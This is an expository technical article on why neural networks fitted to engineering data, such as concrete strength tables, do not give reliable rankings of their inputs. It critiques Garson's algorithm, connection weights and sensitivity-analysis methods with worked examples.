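# Why neural networks fitted to engineering data do not yield a reliable ranking of their inputs

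## What does it mean to rank the inputs of a neural network?

A feed-forward neural network is a mathematical function that predicts one quantity from several measured variables, called its inputs, by passing weighted sums of them through one or more layers of simple nonlinear units. Engineers have fitted such networks to measured data since the early 1990s. *Recent Advances and Future Challenges for Artificial Neural Systems in Geotechnical Engineering* (Shahin, Jaksa and Maier, 2009) lists applications to the settlement of foundations, the capacity of piles, the stability of slopes and many other problems involving soil. Once the predictions look good, engineers usually want to know which inputs matter most. To rank them, they usually use a method that assigns each input a number, called its importance, and list the inputs from the largest number to the smallest.

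Concrete strength is a common example. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Concrete Compressive Strength* (2007) is a public table of 1,030 rows, each listing a concrete mix and its measured strength in megapascals (MPa). Seven of the eight inputs are quantities in kilograms per cubic metre: cement, blast furnace slag, fly ash, water, superplasticizer (an additive that lets a mix flow with less water), coarse aggregate and fine aggregate. The eighth is the age of the concrete in days. Cement, slag and ash together form the binder. The rows come from several older collections. R Documentation's *Compressive Strength of Concrete from Yeh (1998)* reports that the original paper analysed only 727 of about 1,000 samples, and that it is unclear which ones it left out.

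### The network as a formula

For a network with one layer of hidden units (the nonlinear units between the inputs and the output), Chakma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Analysis of Temperature Effects on Mechanical Strength*, write the predicted strength in essentially this form:

$$\hat{y} = \psi_0\left(b_0 + \sum_{r=1}^{H} v_r\,\psi\left(b_r + \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_{rj}x_j\right)\right)$$

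Here $x_1,\dots,x_p$ are the inputs. Hidden unit $r$ multiplies each input by a weight $w_{rj}$, adds the products and a constant $b_r$, and passes the sum through a fixed curve $\psi$. The curve might be S-shaped, or zero for negative sums and a rising straight line for positive ones. The output multiplies each hidden unit's result by a second weight $v_r$ and adds everything up. The outer function $\psi_0$ usually leaves this sum unchanged when the target is a quantity such as strength. With eight inputs and ten hidden units, the formula has 101 adjustable numbers.

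Training a network means searching for values for its weights. A computer starts with random weights, then repeatedly predicts the strength of the mixes in the training data and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A number called the seed fixes the random choices. Training the same network on the same rows with a different seed produces different weights, often with about the same error.

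A network can fit its training rows closely and still do badly on new ones, so engineers hold some rows back and measure the error there. Chakma and colleagues used 80% of their rows for training and 20% for testing. This test measures only how accurate the predictions are, so two networks can do equally well on it even if they use the inputs differently.

Engineering data sets are small by machine-learning standards. The UCI table has 1,030 rows, and Chakma and colleagues compiled 1,204 rows with 17 inputs from published tests on fibre-reinforced concrete. *Advanced Methods in Neural Networks-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (Cao, Alkayem and colleagues) uses 168 rows with six inputs for ground movement above metal mines. *Explainable artificial intelligence in construction engineering and management* (Naghdi, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 55 journal articles, lists small, unbalanced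 data sets among the field's main problems.

Many of the inputs are also dependent, meaning that the value of one carries information about another. Some are linked by arithmetic. The ingredients in a cubic metre of mix must add up to that volume, so more of one leaves less room for the rest, and the water-to-binder ratio depends by definition on the amounts of water and cement. (Chakma and colleagues describe the correlation between cement and that ratio as negative, as it should be, but print it as 0.60, without the minus sign.) Other inputs are linked by laboratory habit. Test specimens come in standard sizes, and in the same data the correlation between specimen width and length is 1.00.

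### Why no single number in the network is the effect of an input

The older alternative to a network is a linear equation:

$$\hat{y} = a_0 + a_1x_1 + \dots + a_px_p$$

The coefficient $a_j$ is the change in predicted strength when input $j$ increases by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. This change is the same for every mix. *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models*, a 2025 paper that uses concrete data, describes the common practice of measuring an input's importance by the absolute value of its coefficient.

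Even here a ranking needs a common scale. Suppose cement and superplasticizer both have a coefficient of 0.1 MPa per kilogram. SCI2S's *Concrete dataset* lists their ranges in the UCI data as 102 to 540 kg for cement and 0 to about 32 kg for superplasticizer. Over these ranges, cement changes the prediction by 44 MPa and superplasticizer by 3 MPa. Once the engineer has picked a scale, the ranking of the equation's inputs follows directly from its coefficients, although the coefficients themselves become unreliable when the inputs are dependent.

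The corresponding quantity in a network is the slope of the prediction with respect to one input. With $\psi_0$ left out, it is:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{r=1}^{H} v_r\,w_{rj}\,\psi'\left(b_r + \sum_{k=1}^{p} w_{rk}x_k\right)$$

All the inputs appear inside $\psi'$, the steepness of the curve. The slope for cement therefore depends on the cement itself as well as the water, the age and all the other inputs.

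A made-up network with two hidden units is enough to show what this does to a ranking. Let $c$ be cement and $a$ be age, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let the predicted strength be

$$\hat{y} = 30 + 20\max(0,\,2c + a - 1) - 40\max(0,\,0.5 - a)$$

| Mix | $c$ | $a$ | Predicted strength (MPa) | Slope for cement | Slope for age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little cement, young | 0.3 | 0.2 | 18 | 0 | 40 |
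| Much cement, young | 0.8 | 0.2 | 34 | 40 | 60 |
| Much cement, old | 0.8 | 0.8 | 58 | 40 | 20 |

Age has the larger slope in both young mixes, and cement has the larger slope in the old one. Getting a single number for cement requires combining its slopes, and the result depends on which mixes are averaged. Over the three rows of the table, the average slope is 40 for age and about 27 for cement. Over a set of old mixes, cement would have the larger average. The network is the same in both cases, so a ranking of its inputs always depends on the set of mixes and the rule for combining their slopes.

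The network's formula can still be inspected. Shahin and colleagues mention foundation studies in which the trained network was small enough to write out as a fairly simple equation. A reader can compute with such an equation, but it still has no coefficient that belongs to one input alone.

### Three meanings of influence

The word "matter" is also ambiguous. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) distinguishes three meanings of importance, following earlier work by Jiang and Owen. An input may be important because changing it greatly changes the prediction, because removing it makes the predictions less accurate, or because changing it changes the outcome itself.

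The first meaning is how much one fitted network uses the input. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a version of this based on accuracy, and calls it "model reliance" rather than "importance" so that nobody mistakes it for a statement about the world. The second is how much information the input contains, whichever model extracts it. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) defines this as the predictive power that the best possible predictor loses without the input. The third is the input's effect on the concrete itself, such as how much stronger the concrete gets if an engineer adds 20 kg of cement to the mix.

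The specimen sizes in the data of Chakma and colleagues show how much the three can differ. Width and length have a correlation of 1.00 and identical summary statistics, which suggests that they are at least nearly equal in every row. If they are exactly equal, then three otherwise identical networks, one using only width, one using only length, and one taking half its signal from each, will make the same predictions on all 1,204 rows. No test on those rows could tell them apart.

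In the first sense of influence, the three networks have three different rankings, all correct. In the second sense, width and length both score zero, because a predictor without one can still use the other. Withholding both might make the predictions much worse. A ranking in the third sense would require knowing how the measured strength changes when someone casts a wider specimen of the same length, and the data contain no such specimen.

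An importance computed from a trained network starts out with only the first meaning. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) states that such a measure can at most describe the fitted function accurately. It also warns against treating the result as a causal effect when the data are observational, as most compiled concrete test data are. For the importance to have the second meaning, the network must at least be close to the best possible predictor. The third meaning requires assumptions about causes that a good fit cannot supply.

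### Marginal and conditional

Many methods measure an input's importance by replacing its value with another and observing how the prediction changes. When inputs are dependent, the analyst must also choose where the replacement value comes from, and this choice affects nearly every method.

For a specimen 10 cm wide and 10 cm long, a marginal replacement picks a new width from the whole table without regard to the length, and could produce a specimen 15 cm wide and 10 cm long. Width and length are equal in the data, so the training set contains nothing like this specimen and the network's prediction for it is extrapolation. A conditional replacement picks only widths that occur with a length of 10 cm. The only such width is 10 cm, so the prediction doesn't change and width gets no importance. Cement and the water-to-binder ratio are less tightly linked, so conditional replacement still lets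 cement vary, though over less than its full range.

The terms "marginal" and "conditional" also describe an input's association with the output. An input has a marginal association with strength if knowing it alone improves the prediction, and a conditional association if it still improves the prediction once the other inputs are known. Width has a weak marginal association with strength (a correlation of −0.186) but no conditional association once length is known.

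An input that is useless alone can also be informative in combination with another. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of two independent coin flips and an output that equals 1 when exactly one coin shows heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the output, but the two together determine it. They add that no importance score can give insight into more than one type of association at once. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing these scores, likewise treats marginal versus conditional as a central distinction among the methods.

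Neither choice is right in general. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. Someone who wants to know what each adds beyond the other should want the overlap to lower both scores, but someone with another aim could reasonably call this a distortion.

The data of Chakma and colleagues show this difference. The inputs most strongly correlated with strength are cement (0.459) and the water-to-binder ratio (−0.404), with temperature well behind at −0.203. Their best models were boosted decision trees rather than networks, and for these they also computed SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs. By this measure, temperature came first, fine aggregate second and superplasticizer third. One likely reason is that the mixes differ so much that temperature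 alone explains little of the variation in strength, while heating a given mix changes its strength considerably.

Superplasticizer's third place is harder to believe, given that its correlation with strength is only 0.046. Three-quarters of the rows have 6.6 kg or less per cubic metre, but the largest value is 1,030 kg, about 32 times the UCI maximum, which looks like an error in the compiled data. Values that odd may only show which study a row came from, and a model can use that information to improve its predictions without any chemistry being involved.

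### The claim that networks cannot rank their inputs

Engineers often describe neural networks as black boxes, and some conclude that a network cannot rank its inputs. Lu, AbouRizk and Hermann (2001) come close to this claim in *Sensitivity Analysis of Neural Networks in Spool Fabrication Productivity Studies*, an article on pipe fabrication, where they write that learning algorithms of this kind "do not give information on the effect of each input parameter". Cao and colleagues say more mildly that the effect of each input is "difficult to determine". Shahin and colleagues explain that the network stores what it has extracted from the data in a set of weights that are hard to interpret. Londhe, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Artificial Neural Network Mystery*, still describe a black box whose knowledge is hidden in weights and biases.

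Engineers can compute a ranking from a trained network, so the claim is false if it means that nobody can. Even those who complain about black boxes try to analyze them. Lu and colleagues test how a trained network responds to changes, and Cao and colleagues review several ranking methods before proposing their own. *Global Sensitivity Analysis Methodology for Construction Simulation Models* (2024) applies a network-based sensitivity analysis to the UCI concrete data and checks the results against existing knowledge of concrete. Structural engineers now routinely do such computations for machine-learning models in general. *Making the Black Box Transparent*, by Zaker Esteghamati, Wang and colleagues, tabulates representative studies of materials and components, nearly all of which use SHAP.

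The weak reading of the claim, that an engineer cannot rely on the ranking a network produces, is much harder to dismiss. Cao and colleagues trained 50 ordinary feed-forward networks on the mining data, varying the number of hidden units or layers, then kept the 15 with the lowest error and ranked the six inputs in each. Depth of excavation came first in eight of the networks, the slope of the ore body in six, and the consistency of the upper wall rock in one. The bottom of the ranking varied less, with the thickness and length of the ore body taking the last two places in 12 of the 15.

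The choice of importance measure can matter as much as the choice of network. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, applied four measures to repeated samples of the UCI concrete data, with the water-to-binder ratio in place of water. Their own measure ranked that ratio and age highest. A closely related measure ranked age first and cement second, and usually gave the ratio little importance, which contradicts what engineers know about concrete. The study used no neural network, so this disagreement wasn't caused by one.

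*Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026) compares SHAP rankings from a neural network and two tree-based models that predict the strength of alkali-activated slag, a binder that sets without ordinary cement. Curing age ranked first in all three models, and the other most influential inputs were largely the same. The paper attributes the minor differences to how each model handles correlated inputs. This agreement counts against applying the weak reading to every case, at least for an input as dominant as curing age. It is weaker evidence about the physical system, because three models fitted to the same data can share the same mistake.

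## Can the importance of an input be read from the weights?

Training changes only a network's weights and constants, so whatever the network learns from the data must be in them. Researchers in several fields have therefore tried to rank the inputs by doing arithmetic on the weights. This method is quick and always produces a ranking, but many different sets of weights give the same predictions, and the usual formulas can rank the inputs differently for each set.

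### Different weights, same predictions

A simple measure of an input's importance is the sum of the absolute values of the weights from that input to the hidden units. But *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) points out that a large weight into a hidden unit means little if the weights after that unit are small.

Single weights are also partly arbitrary. The prediction of a one-layer network is a sum over its hidden units, so swapping two units together with all their weights changes nothing. The signs are arbitrary too if the hidden units use the S-shaped curve tanh, because

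$$v\tanh(z) = (-v)\tanh(-z)$$

Reversing the signs of all of a tanh unit's input weights, its constant and its output weight does not change the network's prediction. A positive weight from cement to a hidden unit therefore doesn't mean that cement raises the predicted strength. For a network with ten tanh units, reordering the units and reversing signs alone give $10! \times 2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, sets of weights with identical predictions.

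If a hidden unit outputs zero for negative sums and a straight line rising from zero for positive ones, its weights can also be rescaled without changing the prediction. For example, all its incoming weights and its constant can be divided by 5 if its output weight is multiplied by 5. *Feature Selection Based on Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints* (2020) adjusts its importance measure to allow for the same kind of rescaling in a special layer placed after the inputs.

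None of these changes affects the sum, over all hidden units, of the weight into each unit times the weight out of it. Garson's algorithm and the connection-weights method, the two methods that *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) calls popular for neural networks, both start from these products. They avoid the simplest objections but have other problems.

### Garson's algorithm

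Garson published his algorithm in 1991, and Goh modified it in 1995. In the notation of the network formula above, with $w_{rj}$ leading into hidden unit $r$ and $v_r$ out of it, the algorithm has four steps:

1. For each input and each hidden unit, multiply the absolute values of $w_{rj}$ and $v_r$.
2. Within each hidden unit, divide each input's product by the sum over all inputs. This is the input's share of the unit.
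3. Add up each input's shares over all hidden units.
4. Divide by the total for all inputs, so that the results sum to 100%.

As a formula, with $H$ hidden units:

$$G_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{r=1}^{H}\frac{|w_{rj}v_r|}{\sum_{k}|w_{rk}v_r|} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{r=1}^{H}\frac{|w_{rj}|}{\sum_{k}|w_{rk}|}$$

The second form follows because $v_r$ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* gives the simplified form without comment. The code in *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, from NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistics language R, performs the same division. As a result, every hidden unit counts equally, including units that contribute almost nothing to the prediction.

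A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows what this does:

$$f = \tanh(x_1 + 3x_2) + \tanh(x_1 - 3x_2)$$

In both units, $x_1$ has a weight of size 1 and $x_2$ a weight of size 3. Their shares are 25% and 75% in each unit, so Garson's algorithm gives $x_1$ an importance of 25% and $x_2$ 75%.

Adding a third hidden unit, $0.001\tanh(10x_1)$, changes the prediction by at most 0.001. But $x_1$ has a 100% share of that unit, so the importances become 50% and 50%. Splitting a unit into two identical copies, each with half the output weight, can also change the percentages, even though the prediction stays the same.

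### Connection weights

Olden and Jackson proposed the connection-weights method in 2002, together with a randomisation test for its results. De Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, give its formula, which in the notation used here is:

$$C_j = \sum_{r=1}^{H} w_{rj}v_r$$

The connection weights method scores each input by multiplying its weight into each hidden unit by the weight out of that unit, keeping the sign, and adding the products over all hidden units. Unlike in Garson's algorithm, the output weights do not drop out of the calculation, so a hidden unit that barely affects the output adds almost nothing to the score. NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights* lists the signs as another advantage over that algorithm, because contributions in opposite directions offset each other.

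| Hidden unit | Weight from $x_1$ | Weight from $x_2$ | Output weight | Product for $x_1$ | Product for $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Sum | | | | 2 | 0 |

For the original two-unit network, this method gives $x_1$ an importance of 2 and $x_2$ an importance of 0, whereas Garson's algorithm ranks $x_2$ first.

The predictions show where each method goes wrong:

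| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 |

When both inputs are near zero, the function barely depends on $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 0.1 while $x_2$ is 0 increases $f$ by 0.199, and then raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers it by only 0.017. Garson's 75% is very misleading here. But when $x_1$ is 1, moving $x_2$ from 0 to 1 removes nearly the whole prediction, so the zero from the connection weights is just as misleading. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021), which applies both methods to forecasts of radon in an underground laboratory, notes that inputs of low relevance get connection weights close to zero, but $x_2$ shows that an input with a connection weight of zero can still be relevant.

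The connection weights fail because they leave out the steepness of each hidden unit, which multiplies the unit's product in the slope formula given earlier. If every unit has the same steepness, the slope is proportional to $C_j$. This happens at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, where the slopes are exactly 2 and 0. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, the first unit is almost flat and the second is steep, so the products for $x_2$, 3 and −3, no longer cancel. The slopes there are 1.08 for $x_1$ and −2.71 for $x_2$. The connection weights therefore summarize a network well when it is close to a linear equation, but can summarize it poorly otherwise.

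They also depend on more than the predictions. Take two inputs $x$ and $z$, both scaled to run from −1 to 1, and let the prediction be $\lvert x\rvert + 0.5z$. At least three networks make exactly this prediction for every row in that range:

| Network | Formula | $C$ for $x$ | $C$ for $z$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x) + 0.5\max(0,z+1) - 0.5$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | $2\max(0,x) - \max(0,x+1) + 0.5\max(0,z+1) + 0.5$ | 1 | 0.5 |
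| C | $2\max(0,-x) + \max(0,x+1) + 0.5\max(0,z+1) - 1.5$ | −1 | 0.5 |

The connection weights rank $z$ first in network A and $x$ first in the other two, and networks B and C disagree on the direction of the effect of $x$. No data within the range could distinguish the three networks. The penalty on large weights that engineers often add in training does not settle which ranking is right. It favours network A, in which $x$ scores zero.

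De Oña and Garrido trained 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights. When they calculated importance from the connection weights, the relative importance of any input could fall anywhere between 0% and 100%.

Garson's algorithm in its usual form handles only one hidden layer, but NeuralNetTools extends the connection weights method to several layers by multiplying the weights along every path from input to output. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* doubts that weight-based measures work well in deep networks, because the weights out of an inactive unit don't reflect its importance. For example, a unit that outputs zero for most rows can still have large incoming and outgoing weights.

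### The scale of the inputs

Engineers usually rescale the inputs before training, by subtracting a constant $m_j$ from each input and dividing by a measure of its spread $s_j$. The weights then refer to the rescaled input. To compute the same function of the original inputs, a network needs weights of

$$\tilde{w}_{rj} = s_j\,w_{rj}$$

and the connection weight of input $j$ is also $s_j$ times as large. In the tanh example, measuring $x_2$ in units one-third the size changes its weights from 3 to 1. Garson's algorithm then gives 50% to each input, although the function is the same.

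This matters most for inputs with extreme values, such as the suspect 1,030 kg of superplasticizer in the fibre-reinforced concrete data. If each input is rescaled by its range and the true maximum were 32 kg, as in the UCI data, correcting the error would make superplasticizer's connection weight about 32 times smaller, even if the network still computed the same function of the mix. Retraining would probably change the function somewhat, but a ranking that can change this much because of one value in the data is fragile.

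Niño-Adan, Portillo and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Influence on ANN-Based Models Performance*, treat this as an oversight in earlier work and propose a correction. They compare scaling by the standard deviation, the range and the median absolute deviation, and divide each input's combined weight by the measure the analyst used. This undoes the rescaling, but another scale has to replace it, so they first divide every input by a power of ten that brings its largest value below 1. Cement with a maximum of 540 kg is divided by 1,000. In pounds, the same maximum is about 1,190, so the divisor becomes 10,000. One unit of the new scale is then 4.5 times as much cement, and cement's corrected weight grows by the same factor. Their test networks had no curved hidden units and were therefore linear equations, so the experiments can't show how the correction works when the slopes vary.

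As with a linear equation, the engineer has to choose the scale, for example from the range of mixes a plant could produce. The weights contain no information about that choice.

### The comparisons of 2003 and 2004

Two comparisons from ecology shaped the later use of these methods, but their conclusions differed. In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek (2003) applied seven methods to networks fitted to field data, which predicted the density of brown trout nests in streams from habitat characteristics. The methods included partial derivatives (the slopes of the prediction), a calculation from the weights, small perturbations of the inputs, and several procedures that add or remove inputs. They judged partial derivatives the most useful because this method gave the most complete results. The calculation from the weights, which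 de Oña and Garrido identify as Garson's, ranked the inputs well but was unstable.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that field data can't show which method is accurate, because nobody knows the true importance of the inputs. They instead simulated data from known relationships and compared each method's ranking with the true one. The connection weights method had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, which ecologists used most, scored lowest.

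The two studies reached different conclusions partly because they compared different methods. The 2003 comparison didn't include connection weights, so it could not have found them best. The studies also used different criteria. Gevrey and colleagues looked at how much information a method gives the user and how stable it is, and a method can do well on both counts and still be wrong. Olden and colleagues measured agreement with a known answer, which is the better test of accuracy. According to de Oña and Garrido, the 2004 comparison included all seven of the earlier methods, so the partial derivatives scored no higher than 0.74 on that test.

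The objection to field data is right, but simulations also have a weakness, because someone has to define "true importance". When the simulated relationship is close to linear, the natural choice is the size of each coefficient, which is nearly the same quantity that one calculates from the connection weights. An engineer could therefore learn little about a network like the tanh example from a high score on such data.

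A recent simulation makes this easier to see. Carari, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Importância de variáveis em modelos preditivos*, generated data from

$$Y = 300 + 3.5X_1 - 1.75X_2 + 0.01X_3 + 0\cdot X_4 + \text{noise}$$

with samples of 50, 100 and 500 rows and ten repetitions of each. Garson's algorithm and the connection weights both put $X_1$ first and $X_2$ second every time, so the large gap found in 2004 did not reappear. Carari and colleagues suggest that their data were simply too easy to separate the methods. Both methods also gave some importance to $X_4$, which has no effect. This is unsurprising, because Garson's algorithm gives an input zero only if all its weights are exactly zero.

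Carari and colleagues then added the term $0.8X_1X_2$, and both methods sometimes ranked $X_2$ first. They still treat $X_1$ as the right answer, but the formula gives little support for this. At the average values of 100 for $X_1$ and 60 for $X_2$, one more unit of $X_1$ raises $Y$ by 51.5, and one more unit of $X_2$ raises it by about 78. Over one standard deviation, the effects are 515 and 470. The inputs are close to tied, and which one ranks first depends on whether the effect is measured per unit or per standard deviation. Even when the true formula is known, the correct ranking isn't well defined once inputs interact.

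*An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* randomises one input at a time and measures how much the network's predictive ability falls. On simulated linear, nonlinear and collinear data, this method ranked the inputs correctly every time and did as well as connection weights or better. De Oña and Garrido reviewed the literature up to 2014 and found no consensus on the best method.

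### Garson's algorithm in current papers

Researchers continued to use Garson's algorithm after the 2004 result. Hu, Song and Peng (2026), in *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality*, apply it to a network fitted to 10,885 questionnaires from Wuhan. They report that the category "Healthy & Comfortable" has 25.6% of the influence on happiness and safety has 17.7%, and they recommend policy priorities. In civil engineering, *Study of an SSA-BP Neural Network-Based Strength Prediction Model for Slag–Cement-Stabilized Soil* (2025) uses a related calculation, which passes the contributions of five inputs through two hidden layers, and states that this "effectively deconstructs" the black box.

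The name "Garson" now covers several formulas. *Prediction of speed of sound of deep eutectic solvents* (2025) prints a version that multiplies each share by the unit's output weight and keeps the sign of that weight. If the output weights have mixed signs, this version can produce importances below 0% or above 100%. The missing absolute values may be a misprint. Niño-Adan and colleagues add the signed products before taking the absolute value. For the tanh example, their version gives $x_1$ 100% and $x_2$ 0%, while the usual one gives 25% and 75%.

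Most papers don't print their weights, so readers can't check the percentages. Kiasadr, Sajjadi and Baghayeri (2025), in *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, do print them. They measure two similar pollutants, 2-nitrophenol and 4-nitrophenol, in the same water sample. Each of their two networks takes two peak currents from an electrode, one for each substance, and predicts the concentration of one substance. Recomputing the importances from the printed weights gives:

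| Network predicts | Calculation | 2-nitrophenol current | 4-nitrophenol current |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-nitrophenol | Garson, as reported | 59% | 41% |
| 2-nitrophenol | Garson, recomputed | 50% | 50% |
| 2-nitrophenol | Connection weights | 2.81 | 0.51 |
| 4-nitrophenol | Garson, as reported | 36% | 64% |
| 4-nitrophenol | Garson, recomputed | 36% | 64% |
| 4-nitrophenol | Connection weights | 1.42 | −3.85 |

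Kiasadr and colleagues take the reported percentages as a sign that the networks work well, because each network relies most on the current of the substance it predicts. The 4-nitrophenol percentages can be reproduced from the printed weights, but the 2-nitrophenol weights give a tie between the two inputs. Those weights may belong to a different network, because the text describes the 2-nitrophenol network as having two hidden units and the table lists four. With four hidden units, it would have 17 adjustable numbers, fitted to 18 training samples.

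The −3.85 is stranger, because all three hidden units of the 4-nitrophenol network contribute a negative product for the 4-nitrophenol current. If the units use increasing activation functions, as is standard, the predicted concentration of 4-nitrophenol must fall whenever its own current rises. But when each substance was calibrated alone, its current rose with concentration. Either the table has a sign error or the network has learned an odd relationship from the mixtures. Garson's percentages would be the same in both cases because the algorithm discards the signs.

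## What does sensitivity analysis of a trained network measure?

A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs of a trained network and records how the prediction responds. Two networks that compute the same function give the same result even if their weights differ, whereas Garson's algorithm and the connection weights method can give different results for them. The analyst must choose the starting input values, how far to move each input and how to combine the responses, and each of these choices can change the ranking.

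A small function makes it possible to work out every measure exactly:

$$f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$$

The three inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose a trained network computes this function perfectly, so a bad fit cannot cause any disagreement between rankings. The first input affects the output on its own, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ affect it only through their product, which is called an interaction.

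### Slopes and their averages

The slope formula given earlier is for one hidden layer. For deeper networks, the chain rule of calculus multiplies the weights and the steepness of the units layer by layer. With two hidden layers, the slopes for all the inputs are

$$\nabla\hat{y} = W_1^{\top}D_1W_2^{\top}D_2\,v$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ contain the weights into the two hidden layers, and $v$ contains the output weights. $D_1$ and $D_2$ contain the slope of each hidden unit at the chosen inputs. Without $D_1$ and $D_2$, the formula gives the connection weights.

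For the example function, the slopes are $1$, $2x_3$ and $2x_2$. A local sensitivity analysis evaluates them at a single point, often the mean of the data. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) describes this as the earliest approach. At the mean, where all three inputs are zero, the slopes are 1, 0 and 0, so only $x_1$ seems to matter. At $x_2 = x_3 = 1$, they are 1, 2 and 2, so $x_1$ ranks last.

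*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) finds the same dependence on location in the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions circle around two lobes and sometimes switch between them. The slopes are small on the lobes and largest between them, where a small change can send the solution to the other lobe.

Global methods combine the responses over many points. With $s_{ij}$ as the slope for input $j$ in row $i$, and $N$ rows, three common averages are:

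$$M_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ij} \qquad A_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |s_{ij}| \qquad Q_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ij}^2}$$

In the example, the signed averages $M_j$ are 1, 0 and 0, the absolute averages $A_j$ are 1, 1.60 and 1.60, and the root mean squares $Q_j$ are 1, 2 and 2. The input $x_1$ therefore ranks first by the signed average but last by the other two measures. The slope for $x_2$ has the same sign as $x_3$, so its positive and negative values cancel in the signed average.

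Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, show the same cancellation in a fitted network. They trained ten hidden units on simulated data with $Y = X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$ plus a little noise, and added a third input that has no effect:

| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed average slope | −0.005 | −0.486 | −0.003 |
| Root mean square slope | 1.94 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

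By the signed average, $X_1$ is about as unimportant as the irrelevant input. Positive and negative slopes can also cancel in real data. In a network that Pizarroso and colleagues fitted to electricity demand in Madrid, the slope for temperature is negative in winter, when people heat their homes, and positive in summer, when they cool them.

Cao and colleagues give a formula that sums the signed slope of the output with respect to each input over the training rows, and they treat the input with the highest total as the most important. If the formula is printed correctly, an input that strongly lowers the output would rank last.

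NeuralSens is an R package that computes these slopes for networks built with other packages, including nnet, neuralnet and caret. Users of other software can supply the weights and activation functions directly. The package reports the signed average, the standard deviation and the root mean square of each input's slopes. Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the inputs first. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) averages the absolute slopes of another kind of network over held-out rows and rescales the result to remove the effect of units.

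Pizarroso and colleagues also claim that the slopes will be the same whatever the training conditions, if the network predicts accurately enough. To test this, they trained 50 networks with different starting weights at each of three sizes, and found that the slopes varied negligibly once the networks had enough hidden units. But they used the simulated data above, which have independent inputs and little noise. With near-duplicate inputs, such as specimen width and length in the fibre-reinforced concrete data, equally accurate networks can have very different slopes.

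### Moving one input at a time

The perturb method changes one input in every row and measures how much the prediction error rises. In the version that Cao and colleagues describe, the change is a percentage of the input's value, from 0 to 50% in steps of 5%. For a fraction $\delta$, the importance of input $j$ is

$$P_j(\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(y_i - \hat{y}(\mathbf{x}_i + \delta x_{ij}\mathbf{e}_j)\right)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(y_i - \hat{y}(\mathbf{x}_i)\right)^2$$

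where $y_i$ is the measured output and $\mathbf{e}_j$ means that only input $j$ moves. In the example, a change of 50% raises the mean squared error by 0.25 for $x_1$ and by 1 for each of the other two inputs.

The size of a percentage change depends on where an input's scale has its zero. Raising a temperature by 10% adds 2 degrees if it is recorded as 20 °C, but about 29 degrees if it is recorded as 293 K. Another version of the analysis adds random noise to the input. This avoids the problem, but the analyst must choose how much noise to add to each input.

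The profile method, which Lek and colleagues proposed in the 1990s, moves one input across its whole range while holding all the others at their minimum, then at three levels in between, and finally at their maximum. At each value of the moving input, the analyst takes the median of the five predictions:

$$p_j(t) = \operatorname{median}_{q=1,\dots,5}\;\hat{y}\left(x_j = t,\ \text{other inputs at level } q\right)$$

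Suppose each input in the example runs from −2 to 2, so the levels $c$ are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. When $x_2$ moves, the five predictions are $c(1 + 2t)$, and their median is always zero. The profiles of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are therefore flat, while the profile of $x_1$ is a rising straight line. The profile method ranks $x_1$ first and the perturb method ranks it last, although both methods move one input at a time.

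The profile method can also evaluate the network at impossible inputs, such as a concrete mix with almost every ingredient at its maximum, which would not fit in a cubic metre. Pizarroso and colleagues describe a later version that avoids many unlikely combinations by holding the other inputs at the centres of clusters in the data.

Cao and colleagues applied the perturb method to the sideways movement of a foundation pit 9.71 m deep. They used 25 cases from an earlier study. Each of the five inputs takes five values, and every value of one input occurs exactly once with every value of each other input. They trained a set of networks and kept the best three, which all gave the same ranking.

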